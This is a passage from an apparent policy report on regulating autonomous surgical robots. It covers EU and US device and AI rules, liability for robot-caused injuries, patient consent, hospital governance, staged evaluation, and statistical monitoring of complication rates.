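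The regulation sorts devices into four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). Rule 22 puts a therapeutic device in class III, the highest, if it has a built-in diagnostic function that "significantly determines the patient management". The regulation gives closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators as examples. The rule probably doesn't apply to a robot that mills bone to a surgeon's plan, because it makes no diagnosis during the operation. A robot that identifies the cystic duct and clips it without the surgeon's approval is much more like a defibrillator, which detects the heart's rhythm and acts on it. A manufacturer could argue that recognising anatomy isn't diagnosis, and the rule's wording leaves room for that. If the rule does apply, the clinical evidence and the notified body's review have to meet the standard for the riskiest devices.

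The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body. That takes in a surgical robot whose AI plans or controls its movements. Article 14 then requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The supervisor must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

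- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state"

Article 14 is fairly consistent with the surgical evidence. It requires that oversight be effective and that the robot stop safely, so a stop button alone isn't enough. If a step leaves the surgeon too little time to react, the button probably doesn't satisfy the article, regardless of what the manufacturer writes in the manual. The Act also requires the hospital, as the user of the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

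The right to override is harder to interpret. Suppose a robot has proved better than surgeons at placing clips, and its designers let the surgeon stop it but not change where it places a clip. This design seems defensible under Article 14, because a surgeon who can stop the robot and finish by hand can still disregard its output, and because the article requires the ability to override only as far as is proportionate. But the article could be read to forbid the design, and no court appears to have decided the point.

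The Act has its own version of the change control plan. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the manufacturer specified and had assessed in the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new one. The Medical Device Regulation still applies, and a notified body may need to review the same update under it.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two new dates for high-risk systems. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as AI for hiring staff, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Those products include medical devices, so Article 14 should apply to surgical robots from 2 August 2028. That could still change, because in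 December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices into a group of products to which the high-risk duties don't apply directly. A hospital that buys a robot before 2028 can write the requirements of Article 14 into the purchase contract.

### Is the robot practising medicine?

American states license doctors, while the FDA regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine. This division works well as long as doctors make the medical decisions. Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a robot at the highest levels of autonomy would be both a device and a practitioner, and that neither system was designed for that.

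A robot that decides whether inflamed tissue is safe to cut, or whether to continue an operation at all, is doing something for which the law would require a person to hold a licence. One could argue that a robot remains a tool however capable it becomes. An implanted defibrillator decides when to shock a patient's heart and an insulin pump can adjust its own dose, but neither needs a medical licence, so making a treatment decision can't be enough to count as practising medicine. However, both devices choose among a few responses to a narrow set of measurements, while the robot would be making broader judgements about the operation.

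Under another proposal, the regulator would certify that the device is safe and performs as its manufacturer claims, and the medical profession would license it to make decisions in a particular procedure. As with a surgeon in training, the licence might begin with a period of close supervision and depend on regular reassessment.

The FDA is considering something similar for devices that use generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper suggests assessing a device's competence in a way loosely modelled on how physicians are trained and evaluated, according to the agency's announcement (FDA, 2026), which invited comments until 19 October. The idea draws on parts of a medical career that include licensing examinations, supervised practice and "periodic reevaluation", according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The agency would assess the finished device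 as people will use it, not just the underlying AI model.

The assessment would have two stages, first tests without patients and then evidence from real or realistic clinical conditions. Mondaq lists several options for the second stage, from old patient records to a full prospective study. One of them, shadow deployment, would suit surgery well. The robot would propose clip positions throughout real operations while the surgeon worked as usual, and a panel would later compare its proposals with what the surgeon did. This would add no risk for patients and would show how often the robot would have been wrong.

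The FDA's discussion paper doesn't commit the agency to anything, and it concerns generative AI, not surgical robots in particular. According to Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), such a system would "almost certainly" need new legislation.

A robot's licence should be much narrower than a surgeon's and cover only the steps and patients it has been tested on. An examination can sample a doctor's knowledge because people who answer the sampled questions well can usually handle similar ones, and often realise when they don't know enough. Learned software may pass the same examination and then fail on a case that any resident would find easy.

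Medical boards would also have to work differently, because they usually investigate one doctor at a time, and a software fault affects every robot running the same version. If a robot in Ohio clips the wrong duct because of an error in version 4, the board in Texas needs to act that day. Device regulators are better prepared for this because they can require a nationwide recall. Surgeons know the most about what can go wrong in the operation, but they would have a financial interest in the decision because they would be licensing a competitor. A licensing panel would therefore need members who don't earn their living from the procedure.

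Surgeons' organisations have focused more on gaps in device regulation than on a licence for robots. In a white paper, the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES, 2025) argues that regulators designed the current device classes for products with fixed functions, not for instruments that combine hardware with AI. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), an article by surgeons and researchers at King's College London, expects surgeons to remain in charge of the procedure, responsible for supervision and the main decisions, while scrub nurses supervise the assisting robots. In a commentary on the article, Singh and Kavoussi add that surgeons will need to keep developing the judgement to oversee autonomous systems.

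Surgeons should be certified separately for that judgement, because neither the FDA's authorisation nor a licence for the robot would cover it. The Gray Sheet reported that Intuitive and the surgeons disagreed at the 2015 meeting about who should lead the training of doctors on the company's robots. The manufacturer knows the machine best but profits when more surgeons qualify. For an autonomous step, somebody without that financial interest should test whether the surgeon can spot a bad plan and take over in time.

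## Liability for harm and consent of the patient

A regulator's permission lets a hospital use a robot, but it doesn't settle who pays if the robot injures a patient. Khanna and colleagues ask whether the manufacturer, the hospital or the surgeon will be responsible for an autonomous robot's error, but leave the question open. An injured patient can often sue all three, and the result depends on what went wrong and in which country.

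### Negligence and product liability

In a negligence claim, the patient has to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Courts judge the surgeon against the standard of a competent surgeon in the same position. A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of surgeons it employs. It can also be negligent itself, for instance by letting an untrained surgeon supervise the robot. The hospital's own negligence matters more in the United States, where many surgeons aren't hospital employees.

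In a product liability claim, the patient has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The defect may be in how one robot was built, in the model's design, or in the warnings. Liability is often strict, meaning the manufacturer has to pay even if it was careful. But an injury alone doesn't prove a defect, since a surgeon can cut an artery while using a robot that has no defect.

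In the United States, a patient's ability to sue the manufacturer also depends on how the device reached the market. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval (PMA) blocks most state-law claims that a device's design or warnings were inadequate. Patients can usually still bring those claims over devices with 510(k) clearance, such as today's bone-milling robots. If the FDA required PMAs for robots with more autonomy, patients would get better-tested machines but would find it harder to sue the manufacturers.

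### The duty to warn hospitals about the da Vinci

In September 2008, a surgeon in Washington State used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's cancerous prostate. The surgeon had done 80 to 100 of these operations through an open incision but only two with the robot, both under supervision. The manufacturer, Intuitive, advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier surgery in the lower abdomen. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three such operations. The surgeon tore Taylor's rectum and had to convert to open surgery. Afterwards Taylor was incontinent and couldn't walk without help, and he died about four years later.

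In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court set aside a jury's verdict that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon, and ordered a new trial. The surgeon and the hospital had settled before the first trial. Manufacturers can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, whom lawyers call a "learned intermediary". Justice Owens, writing for the majority, held that the manufacturer must also warn the hospital, which buys the robot and decides which surgeons may use it. The majority also held that strict liability applies to inadequate warnings. The court did not find Intuitive liable for Taylor's injuries.

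Justice Madsen, dissenting, agreed that Intuitive had to warn the hospital but argued that a patient can't sue over a duty owed to somebody else. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, calls the decision an unwarranted expansion of the law. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, considers it an outlier that other states are unlikely to follow.

The majority's reasoning is more persuasive for an autonomous robot than for a da Vinci, whose surgeon can act on most of the warnings alone. With an autonomous robot, the hospital decides who supervises, how many robots that person watches and whether the conventional instruments are in the room. A committee in any state should therefore ask for the manufacturer's warnings in writing. Once it has them, ignoring them will be harder to defend. Taylor's hospital let surgeons operate alone after two supervised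 operations, while experts at the trial said that surgeons need 150 to 250 operations to become confident with the robot.

### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces its 1985 product liability law for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The EU corrected the date in May 2026, and some summaries still say "after 9 December".) Older products stay under the old law, so two identical robots in one hospital may fall under different rules. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two systems will run side by side for about ten years. A major software update could bring an older robot under the new rules, but courts will have to decide when.

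The directive explicitly defines software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that this control continues for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A company that retrains a robot's learned policy therefore remains responsible for the new version.

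The manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence for some products. The defence would be weak if the robot clipped the wrong duct in a patient with unusual anatomy and the manufacturer had never tested the robot on such anatomy.

The law also makes it easier for patients to prove their claims. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs. The court presumes that the robot was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the robot obviously malfunctioned, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Article 14 of the AI Act could become such a requirement for surgical robots in August 2028. A court must also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical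 complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

A surgeon's contributing mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient, and no contract with the hospital can limit that liability. A hospital might count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the robot without the maker's consent, perhaps by disabling a required pause.

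The time limits could prevent some patients from suing. Patients have three years to bring a claim from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. But the claim also expires ten years after the robot's first sale or use, or 25 years if the injury takes a long time to appear. If a robot sold in 2027 injured a patient in 2038, the patient would usually be too late, unless someone had substantially modified the robot in the meantime.

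Countries are implementing the directive at different speeds. Germany published its new law in October 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will also be able to order third parties, such as software suppliers, to disclose evidence. Matheson reports that Ireland had not published a draft law by 4 December. The United Kingdom isn't bound by the directive, but Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) describes a British proposal, open for consultation until January 2027, to treat software as a product.

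Negligence remains a matter for national law. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new rules, while the centre-right opposes them. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 creates a rebuttable presumption of causation for people harmed by AI and lets them sue the liability insurer directly. In most of the EU, however, a patient will now get more help in proving that a robot was defective than in proving that a surgeon was careless.

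### One injury in four versions

Suppose a robot's cutter injures the artery behind the knee while milling the top of the shin bone, and the patient can no longer walk far. In the American case, the robot has 510(k) clearance. In the European case, its manufacturer sold it after 8 December 2026. The table shows who would probably be liable on general principles, but the details vary between states and countries.

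| What happened | Surgeon | Hospital | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software outlined the bone wrongly, and the surgeon approved the plan | Liable if a careful surgeon would have noticed | Liable for a careless employee, or for allowing too little time to check | Probably liable if the wrong outline counts as a defect |
| The surgeon overrode a good plan and extended the cut towards the artery | Probably liable | Liable for a careless employee, or for poor training | Probably not liable, unless the display was misleading |
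| The cutter drifted for ten seconds while the surgeon talked to a colleague | Probably liable | Liable for a careless employee, or for poor rules on supervision | Probably liable for the drift |
| The cutter jumped and reached the artery in a fifth of a second | Probably not liable | Liable if it ignored a known risk | Probably liable |

The hardest legal problem in the first version is whether an occasional error by learned software is a defect. Suppose the planner outlines one bone in 1,000 wrongly and surgeons outline three in 1,000 wrongly. The manufacturer would argue that the software is safer than leaving the outline to surgeons and that no software is perfect. The patient would argue that anyone is entitled to expect a plan that doesn't run through an artery. Both arguments fit the European definition of a defect. Many American states require the patient to show that a safer design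 was feasible, such as one with a second program that checks the outline.

Liability is clearer when a surgeon overrules a robot's good plan, because the surgeon made the decision that caused the harm. That surgeon will probably bear the blame alone, while one who accepts a bad plan may share it with the manufacturer. Fear of a lawsuit could therefore push surgeons to accept plans they doubt. A surgeon who records the reason for an override, such as a bone spur missing from the scan, will be easier to defend.

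The patient's position differs most between the two legal systems in the third version. Suppose the damages are $1 million or €1 million, and a court finds the surgeon 60% responsible and the manufacturer 40%. In some American states each defendant pays only its own share, so the patient can collect just $400,000 from the manufacturer. In the EU, if the drift was a defect, the patient can claim the full €1 million from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the surgeon or hospital.

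The American manufacturer might also argue that the surgeon's inattention was a superseding cause, a later act so unforeseeable that it ends the manufacturer's responsibility. The majority, in an opinion by Owens, allowed a jury to consider this defence because Taylor's surgeon had ignored specific warnings. The defence should be harder to establish when a supervising surgeon's attention wandered, because a manufacturer can foresee that lapse.

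In the fourth version, the step leaves a supervising surgeon too little time to prevent the injury. The patient's lawyer would argue that the manufacturer should have built in a forbidden zone around the artery. The surgeon could still be liable for a different mistake, such as using the robot on a patient outside its operating envelope.

Someone first has to establish which version of events is correct, using a record of the plan on the screen, the time of approval, the cutter's position and every stop command. The hospital should keep its own copy, because otherwise the patient and surgeon must get the record from a company that may be a defendant.

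### The surgeon who takes the blame

Critics of automation worry about the "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little real control absorbs the blame for a machine's failure. A manufacturer could write in the manual that the surgeon must watch continuously and stop the robot at the first sign of trouble, then cite that instruction after an injury. Intuitive's defence in the Taylor case similarly blamed the surgeon, and its expert witness told the jury that he had been negligent. That criticism was reasonable because the surgeon controlled the instruments and had chosen the patient. An instruction deserves much less weight if no human could follow it in time.

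In principle, negligence law protects the surgeon in the fourth version, since failing to do the impossible isn't careless. In practice, the surgeon is at greater risk because an error can look obvious on a slowed-down recording, the manufacturer understands the logs better than anyone else, and an insurer may settle to avoid a trial. The surgeon may also face a complaint to the medical board even if the manufacturer eventually pays.

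One remedy is to make the manufacturer pay for any injury the robot causes during a delegated step, even if no one can prove a defect. The manufacturer controls the software and can spread the cost across all operations. If such injuries occur in 0.3% of operations and cost an average of $1 million, the manufacturer would have to add $3,000 to the price of each operation to cover them. Halving the injury rate would save it $1,500 per operation, which gives it a good reason to improve the robot.

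However, the rule would have to cover harm that began while the robot was in charge, because a robot could hand back control a second before the injury. The rule would still miss harm from preparing the patient for the robot, and this preparation probably caused the torn tendons in the German hip trial. The manufacturer would also need a defence if the hospital had used the robot outside its operating envelope.

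If the hospital is liable, the patient has a single defendant, which chose the procedure, the supervisor and the staffing. The hospital could then recover money from the manufacturer for faults in the robot. This suits a large hospital with good lawyers, but a small one can't inspect the software and may have to accept the manufacturer's contract, so it could end up paying for errors it had no way to find.

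Under no-fault compensation, a fund pays the patient without proof of carelessness or a defect. Public health bodies in Denmark, Iceland and France already pay claims and then seek the money from manufacturers, according to Legal 500. The European Union's directive lets countries use such schemes, preferably funded without public money, when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022) discusses a German patient who sued over a plastic spinal disc after its manufacturer had gone bankrupt, with only those who provided the treatment left to sue.

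A fund would help most in the fourth version and in cases where nobody can work out what happened. It would still have to separate injuries from the ordinary complications of surgery. If every manufacturer contributed the same amount regardless of its record, the fund would weaken the incentive to build safer robots.

The most workable arrangement is probably for the hospital to compensate the patient first. The manufacturer would then reimburse the hospital for harm that began in a step delegated to the robot, unless the manufacturer shows that the hospital broke the agreed conditions. A no-fault fund could cover the remaining cases. A hospital can negotiate the reimbursement in its purchase contract without waiting for new legislation.

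### What German courts required for Robodoc

A patient can also have a claim if the operation went as planned but nobody explained it properly. In September 1995, surgeons in Germany used Robodoc to fit a woman's artificial hip. The five-and-a-half-hour operation put the implant exactly where it should be but damaged a nerve, and she has had trouble with her leg and foot ever since.

In *Urteil VI ZR 323/04* (2006), the German Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) ruled on the case of a patient whose doctors had used the surgical robot Robodoc. It accepted that using Robodoc was not itself a treatment error. Doctors may use a new method if they have responsibly weighed its expected benefits and risks against standard treatment. But her doctors had to tell her about the manual alternative, because the two methods carried different risks, and to say plainly that a method this new might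 have risks nobody yet knew about. They told her about the manual alternative but did not plainly warn her of possible unknown risks.

The patient still lost, because the doctors had warned her about nerve damage, though only in connection with the conventional operation, and the Bundesgerichtshof held that she had accepted that risk. Doctors needn't pass on mere speculation, and the first study to show more nerve injuries with Robodoc, among those the lower court considered, dated from 2003. This makes the ruling seem less harsh, even if the robot made the damage more likely. The court added that stricter requirements may apply to new methods once suspicions about them become concrete enough.

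The court later treated the plastic spinal disc as a new method even though it had a CE mark, as *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* explains. A German surgeon therefore can't assume that a robot with a CE mark counts as standard treatment. In the United States, some states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, while others require them to disclose what a reasonable doctor normally would.

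### What to tell the patient

Khanna and colleagues say that patients need accurate information about what the robot can do, its risks and how far a person is involved. For a knee replacement, a surgeon might put it like this, with figures from the hospital's own records:

"The robot will cut the ends of both bones, following a plan I have checked, and I'll do the rest. I'll be beside you while it cuts, and I can stop it. In long-term studies, knees cut by this kind of robot lasted about as well as knees cut by hand. Our team has used it on 60 patients, and in five of them I had to finish by hand. The software changed in March, and there may be risks we don't know about yet. I can also do the whole operation by hand."

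This explanation should include the team's own record, because published results may come from far more experienced surgeons. Taylor was the first patient his surgeon operated on without a supervisor, and many people would want to know that before agreeing. The patient should also know who else will be in the room, particularly if an employee of the manufacturer will help run the robot. If the hospital decides to let the robot perform another step after the patient has signed, somebody needs to explain the change and ask for consent again.

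Existing evidence is still a poor guide to whether a hospital's patients would accept an autonomous surgical robot. Khanna and colleagues cite studies in which patients were reluctant to trust AI with diagnosis, and think the same may be true of surgery. In the interviews about semi-autonomous surgery, all participants expected the surgeon to be present. Neither finding shows how many people would let a robot with a known record do one step under supervision. Surveys that ask about "robotic surgery" without explaining the phrase may instead measure attitudes to teleoperation. A hospital could give its own patients the explanation above and count how many choose the manual operation.

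Patients can refuse the robot, and the surgeon should offer a manual operation if the hospital can do one safely. They can't insist on a technique the surgeon is out of practice with, so the hospital may have to refer them elsewhere. Patients who accept the robot should also consent to the surgeon finishing by hand, because nobody can ask them once they are under anaesthetic.

A stroke patient may be unable to speak, and relatives may have only minutes to decide. They need to hear that a robot will do the procedure, whether anyone present could finish it, and how long a transfer to a specialist would take.

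## The hospital's decision to start, widen or withdraw a robot's authority

The hospital has to decide whether to let a robot perform a particular step autonomously on its patients, who will supervise the robot, and when to withdraw permission. A regulator decides whether a company may sell the robot, and a court may later decide who pays for an injury. Hospitals already have procedures for authorising surgeons to use robots, and most committees will start from those.

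### How hospitals authorise surgeons

In the United States, a surgeon needs privileges, a hospital's permission to perform certain operations. The American Urological Association's *Robotic Surgery (Urologic) Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2009), reaffirmed in 2018, leaves the decision to each hospital and suggests minimum requirements. Urologists who learned robotic surgery in training should have taken part in at least 20 cases and worked the console for a key part of at least ten. Those who did not should take a course, practise on simulators and models, and then operate in front of a proctor, an experienced surgeon who watches a newcomer's first cases. The proctor should have done at least 50 robotic operations, including 20 like the one being watched.

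For *Robotic surgery governance structures* (2025), Burke, Devine and colleagues searched for independent guidelines on how hospitals should oversee robotic surgery and found only three, all British. All three call for a dedicated governance group in every hospital that uses surgical robots. Burke and colleagues propose that it include a senior executive, a lead robotic surgeon from each department, an anaesthetist, operating room staff, and people from IT and engineering. The group would meet at least every three months and agree beforehand which events require an urgent meeting.

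Recommendations vary on how many cases a robotic surgeon should complete. The Royal College of Surgeons of England asks for ten proctored cases, or five after a robotic fellowship, and then 20 operations a year. Surgeons who haven't used the robot for 90 days have to pass a simulator test. The Society of Urologic Robotic Surgeons recommends three to five proctored cases, then 20 to 24 operations a year, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*. The AAGL, a society of gynaecological surgeons, also wants at least one case every eight weeks, MDedge reports. Stony Brook Medicine, in New York, has required ten cases every two years and a satisfactory quality review.

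Nobody knows which of these numbers is right. The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery* (2024) says there are no data linking surgeons' performance or their patients' results to how hospitals authorise surgeons.

### What these rules omit when the robot acts alone

The urologists' document describes surgical robots as remote manipulators, and its rules suit such machines. A surgeon who teleoperates a robot practises the necessary skills in every operation, whereas one who supervises an autonomous robot mostly watches and may rarely have to take over. If takeovers happen in 10% of operations, a surgeon has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of completing ten proctored cases without taking over. If they happen in 0.5% of operations, the chance is about 95%.

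When deciding whether to sign off a surgeon, the hospital should count the robot errors the surgeon has detected and the takeovers they have performed, as well as their operations. Khanna and colleagues want surgeons to train in recognising a robot's errors and taking over from it. A surgeon could practise both in a simulator with a proctor, who would sign them off only after, say, ten successful takeovers at different points in the robot's step.

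The urologists' rules also let a surgeon with unrestricted robotic privileges perform other robotic operations, provided the surgeon already has privileges to do them by another method. This works for teleoperation but not for a robot that makes its own decisions, because its software may fail on a second operation even if the surgeon knows that operation well. The requirement for privileges in another method is still worth keeping, because it means the supervising surgeon can finish the operation by hand.

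Burke and colleagues excluded orthopaedics from their review because its robots work differently and need their own governance. The review therefore doesn't cover bone-milling robots, which are among the most autonomous that hospitals already use.

Lead robotic surgeons know the machine well, but they may have asked the hospital to buy it, so the proposed governance group should also include a surgeon who does the same operation without the robot. It also needs someone who can read the robot's logs and someone with the authority to block a software update. The group should issue separate permissions for the surgeon and the robot, and the robot should operate only while both are in force.

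### IDEAL: introducing a robot in stages

IDEAL (idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study) is a framework for testing new operations and surgical devices. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) explains that drug trials are a poor model for surgery because results depend on the surgeon's skill, the technique keeps changing during the first cases, and patients' and surgeons' preferences often make it hard to assign treatments at random.

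Marcus, Ramirez and Khan (2024), in *The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics*, adapted the framework with a large international group. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, summarise the framework's advice for robots that use AI, including testing the AI separately before testing the whole robot. The last column below uses a robot that clips the cystic duct as an example.

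| Stage | What happens | What a committee might require before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0, before patients | Developers test the AI alone, then the robot in simulators | No wrong duct clipped in 60 difficult specimens |
| 1, idea | Surgeons treat fewer than ten carefully chosen patients | An explanation for every failure, and a surgeon who could finish every operation |
| 2a, development | Surgeons treat a few more selected patients and refine the technique | No change to the software or technique during the last 20 operations |
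| 2b, exploration | Several hospitals pool their results and agree which patients and outcomes a trial should study | A steady takeover rate at every hospital |
| 3, assessment | Researchers compare the robot with the best current treatment, preferably at random | No more leaks or repeat operations than with surgeons, within a margin set beforehand |
| 4, long-term study | Hospitals monitor the robot in ordinary use | Not applicable, because monitoring continues as long as the robot is in use |

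A committee should ask what stage the evidence for the delegated step has reached. A teleoperated robot may have been in ordinary use for 20 years while its new automatic clipping function has never been used in a patient. The arms are at stage 4, but the clipping is at stage 0. Until the evidence for a step reaches stage 2b, the hospital should allow the robot to perform that step only within a formal study.

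*Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found that only Intuitive's platform had completed every stage of evaluation, after more than 20 years on the market, and that most platforms had evidence only up to stage 2b. *Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by Coste, Barbot and Chevalier, examined ten marketed robots that use AI and found no published studies of two of them. Only six of the 30 studies it analysed involved more than one hospital.

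Manufacturers can reply that a robot may be out of date by the time a randomised trial ends. Trials also don't always change practice. Zhang and colleagues note that robot use kept rising after the ROLARR trial found no significant advantage over ordinary keyhole surgery. They suggest using results from routine use to design better trials, which can then check those results. That is reasonable, but a hospital shouldn't skip the randomised comparison when the robot will perform an irreversible step. German surgeons were already using Robodoc widely when a randomised trial found more dislocations with it.

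Software updates are harder to fit into the framework because its stages assume that a technique eventually stops changing. The IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024) accepts that evaluation must be continuous as robots gain AI and autonomy. *From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts IDEAL to AI in radiology and neurosurgery, warns against judging maturity by the number of patients, because an algorithm may have been trained on millions of old records without ever being used in live care. The paper distinguishes tests on old records, silent tests during real care, and live use.

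After an update, a hospital could use silent tests, like the shadow deployment among the FDA's options for generative AI. If the new software chose good clip positions in the next 50 gallbladder removals, the robot could resume clipping. If the update gave the robot a new function, such as deciding when to cut, that function would have to start at stage 0.

### The comparison with a resident

Residents also earn independence one procedure at a time. Since 2023 the American Board of Surgery has had general surgery programmes assess residents on 18 activities, such as caring for a patient with gallbladder disease, on a scale that runs from limited participation to readiness for practice. A resident may be ready to remove an appendix with little help but still need close supervision when removing a gallbladder.

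Much of this also applies to a robot. The supervisor watches actual cases, gives the robot more autonomy as its record improves, and withdraws that autonomy after a serious mistake. Permission for one operation doesn't imply permission for another. The AAGL wants surgeons who are new to a robot to begin with simple procedures, and a hospital can likewise start an autonomous robot on an easy step.

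The comparison with a resident fails because a hospital can infer less from a robot's good record. A resident who has removed 50 gallbladders safely has also learned general lessons about anatomy and bleeding, and will usually call for help when something looks strange. A robot with the same record may be unable to recognise a problem that was missing from its training data. It may also repeat a mistake until the manufacturer retrains it, whereas a resident learns from a correction the same day.

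A software update changes every robot that receives it, possibly overnight, whereas residents change gradually and a bad habit usually stays with one person. Suppose 200 hospitals each use the robot for 100 operations a year, and an update causes one extra injury in every 100 operations. Each hospital would see about one extra injury a year and might put it down to bad luck, even though the total across all 200 would be about four a week.

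Sharing the same software also has advantages. A committee can use results from 200 hospitals with the same version to help judge its own robot, if the patients and teams are similar, whereas one resident's good results are little help in judging another resident. A correction can also reach every robot at once. To avoid exposing every hospital to a bad update, the manufacturer could release each version to ten hospitals first and wait for their results.

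### A rule for noticing that results have worsened

The committee can agree beforehand on a rule for when to act by using the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method that updates a score after every case. If it instead waits until the results look bad, it will probably react too late, or overreact to two unlucky cases in a week.

Suppose a complication rate of 2% is acceptable and 4% is not. A complication is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each one adds ln(0.04 ÷ 0.02), or 0.69, to the score. A case without a complication is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.96 ÷ 0.98), or −0.02. The alarm goes off when the score reaches ln(0.80 ÷ 0.05), or 2.77. This threshold gives about a 5% risk of a false alarm if the true rate is 2%, and about an 80% chance of an alarm if it is 4%.

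The following run of cases is invented.

| Cases | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | No complications | −0.10 |
| 6 | Complication | 0.59 |
| 7–14 | No complications | 0.43 |
| 15 | Complication | 1.12 |
| 16–18 | No complications | 1.06 |
| 19 | Complication | 1.75 |
| 20–27 | No complications | 1.59 |
| 28 | Complication | 2.28 |
| 29–33 | No complications | 2.18 |
| 34 | Complication | 2.87, alarm |

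The test also has a lower limit, ln(0.20 ÷ 0.95), or −1.56, which the score reaches after 76 cases in a row without a complication. The committee then accepts that the rate is nearer 2% and restarts the score at zero. If it let the score keep falling, about 200 clean cases would take it to −4, and the robot would then need ten complications in quick succession to set off the alarm. The score should also restart after every software update, so that the old version's good record doesn't delay the detection of problems in the new one.

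Each restart brings another 5% risk of a false alarm. If a robot is performing acceptably, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten tests is about 40%. The hospital should therefore respond to an alarm by suspending the delegation and investigating, without assuming that the robot is at fault. The team may have begun to accept sicker patients, or a new supervisor may still be learning.

The rule's main weakness is that it is slow. If the true rate is 4%, the test needs roughly 250 cases on average to reach a conclusion, or about two and a half years in a department with 100 cases a year. But if an update pushed the rate to 10%, the alarm would usually sound after only about 60 cases.

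Hospitals that run the same software version can get an answer sooner by pooling their cases. *A registry-based modified IDEAL stage 2b evaluation of urological procedures* shows that a registry can be used this way to evaluate a teleoperated robot. A single hospital can also track takeovers, which are more common than complications. If it applied the same test to them, treating a 10% rate as acceptable and 20% as unacceptable, it would need only about 50 cases on average to detect the higher rate. But surgeons may hesitate to take over if they know it counts against a robot they like, so somebody should also review the recordings.

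The score should count complications from the whole operation, because preparing the patient for the robot can do harm even when the cutting goes well. Each case should enter the score only when its follow-up period ends. If complications entered immediately but cases without complications waited 30 days, the score would be too high.

The hospital should respond to a catastrophe immediately, whatever the score. One clip on the main bile duct adds only 0.69 to the score, the same as a minor complication, but it is reason enough to stop using the robot until someone has found the cause.

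### Injuries after software changes

It can be hard to tell whether an update has harmed patients. One example is TruDi, Acclarent's navigation system for sinus surgery, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. Acclarent added machine learning to it in 2021. In February 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after it. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, including two who had strokes after damage to an artery.

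The reports don't prove that the AI caused any of these injuries, and Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says there is no credible evidence that it did. Reports could have increased because more surgeons used the system or because more of them reported problems. If surgeons had used it about 14 times as often after the change, 100 reports would be roughly the same rate as seven before it. Without the number of operations, nobody outside the company can check whether the rate rose.

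TruDi only informs the surgeon, who still moves the instrument and may notice that the display looks wrong. A robot acting on the same wrong position would move the instrument without that check, unless another safeguard stopped it. In 2019, Zimmer Biomet recalled ROSA Brain, a robot that positions instruments for brain surgery, because a software error could send its arm to the wrong place.

Recalls of AI devices often come early. A research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025 linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls, and about 43% of those recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation. Most authorised AI devices analyse images, so this is only indirect evidence about surgical robots. It is still a reason to watch any new version most closely in its first months.

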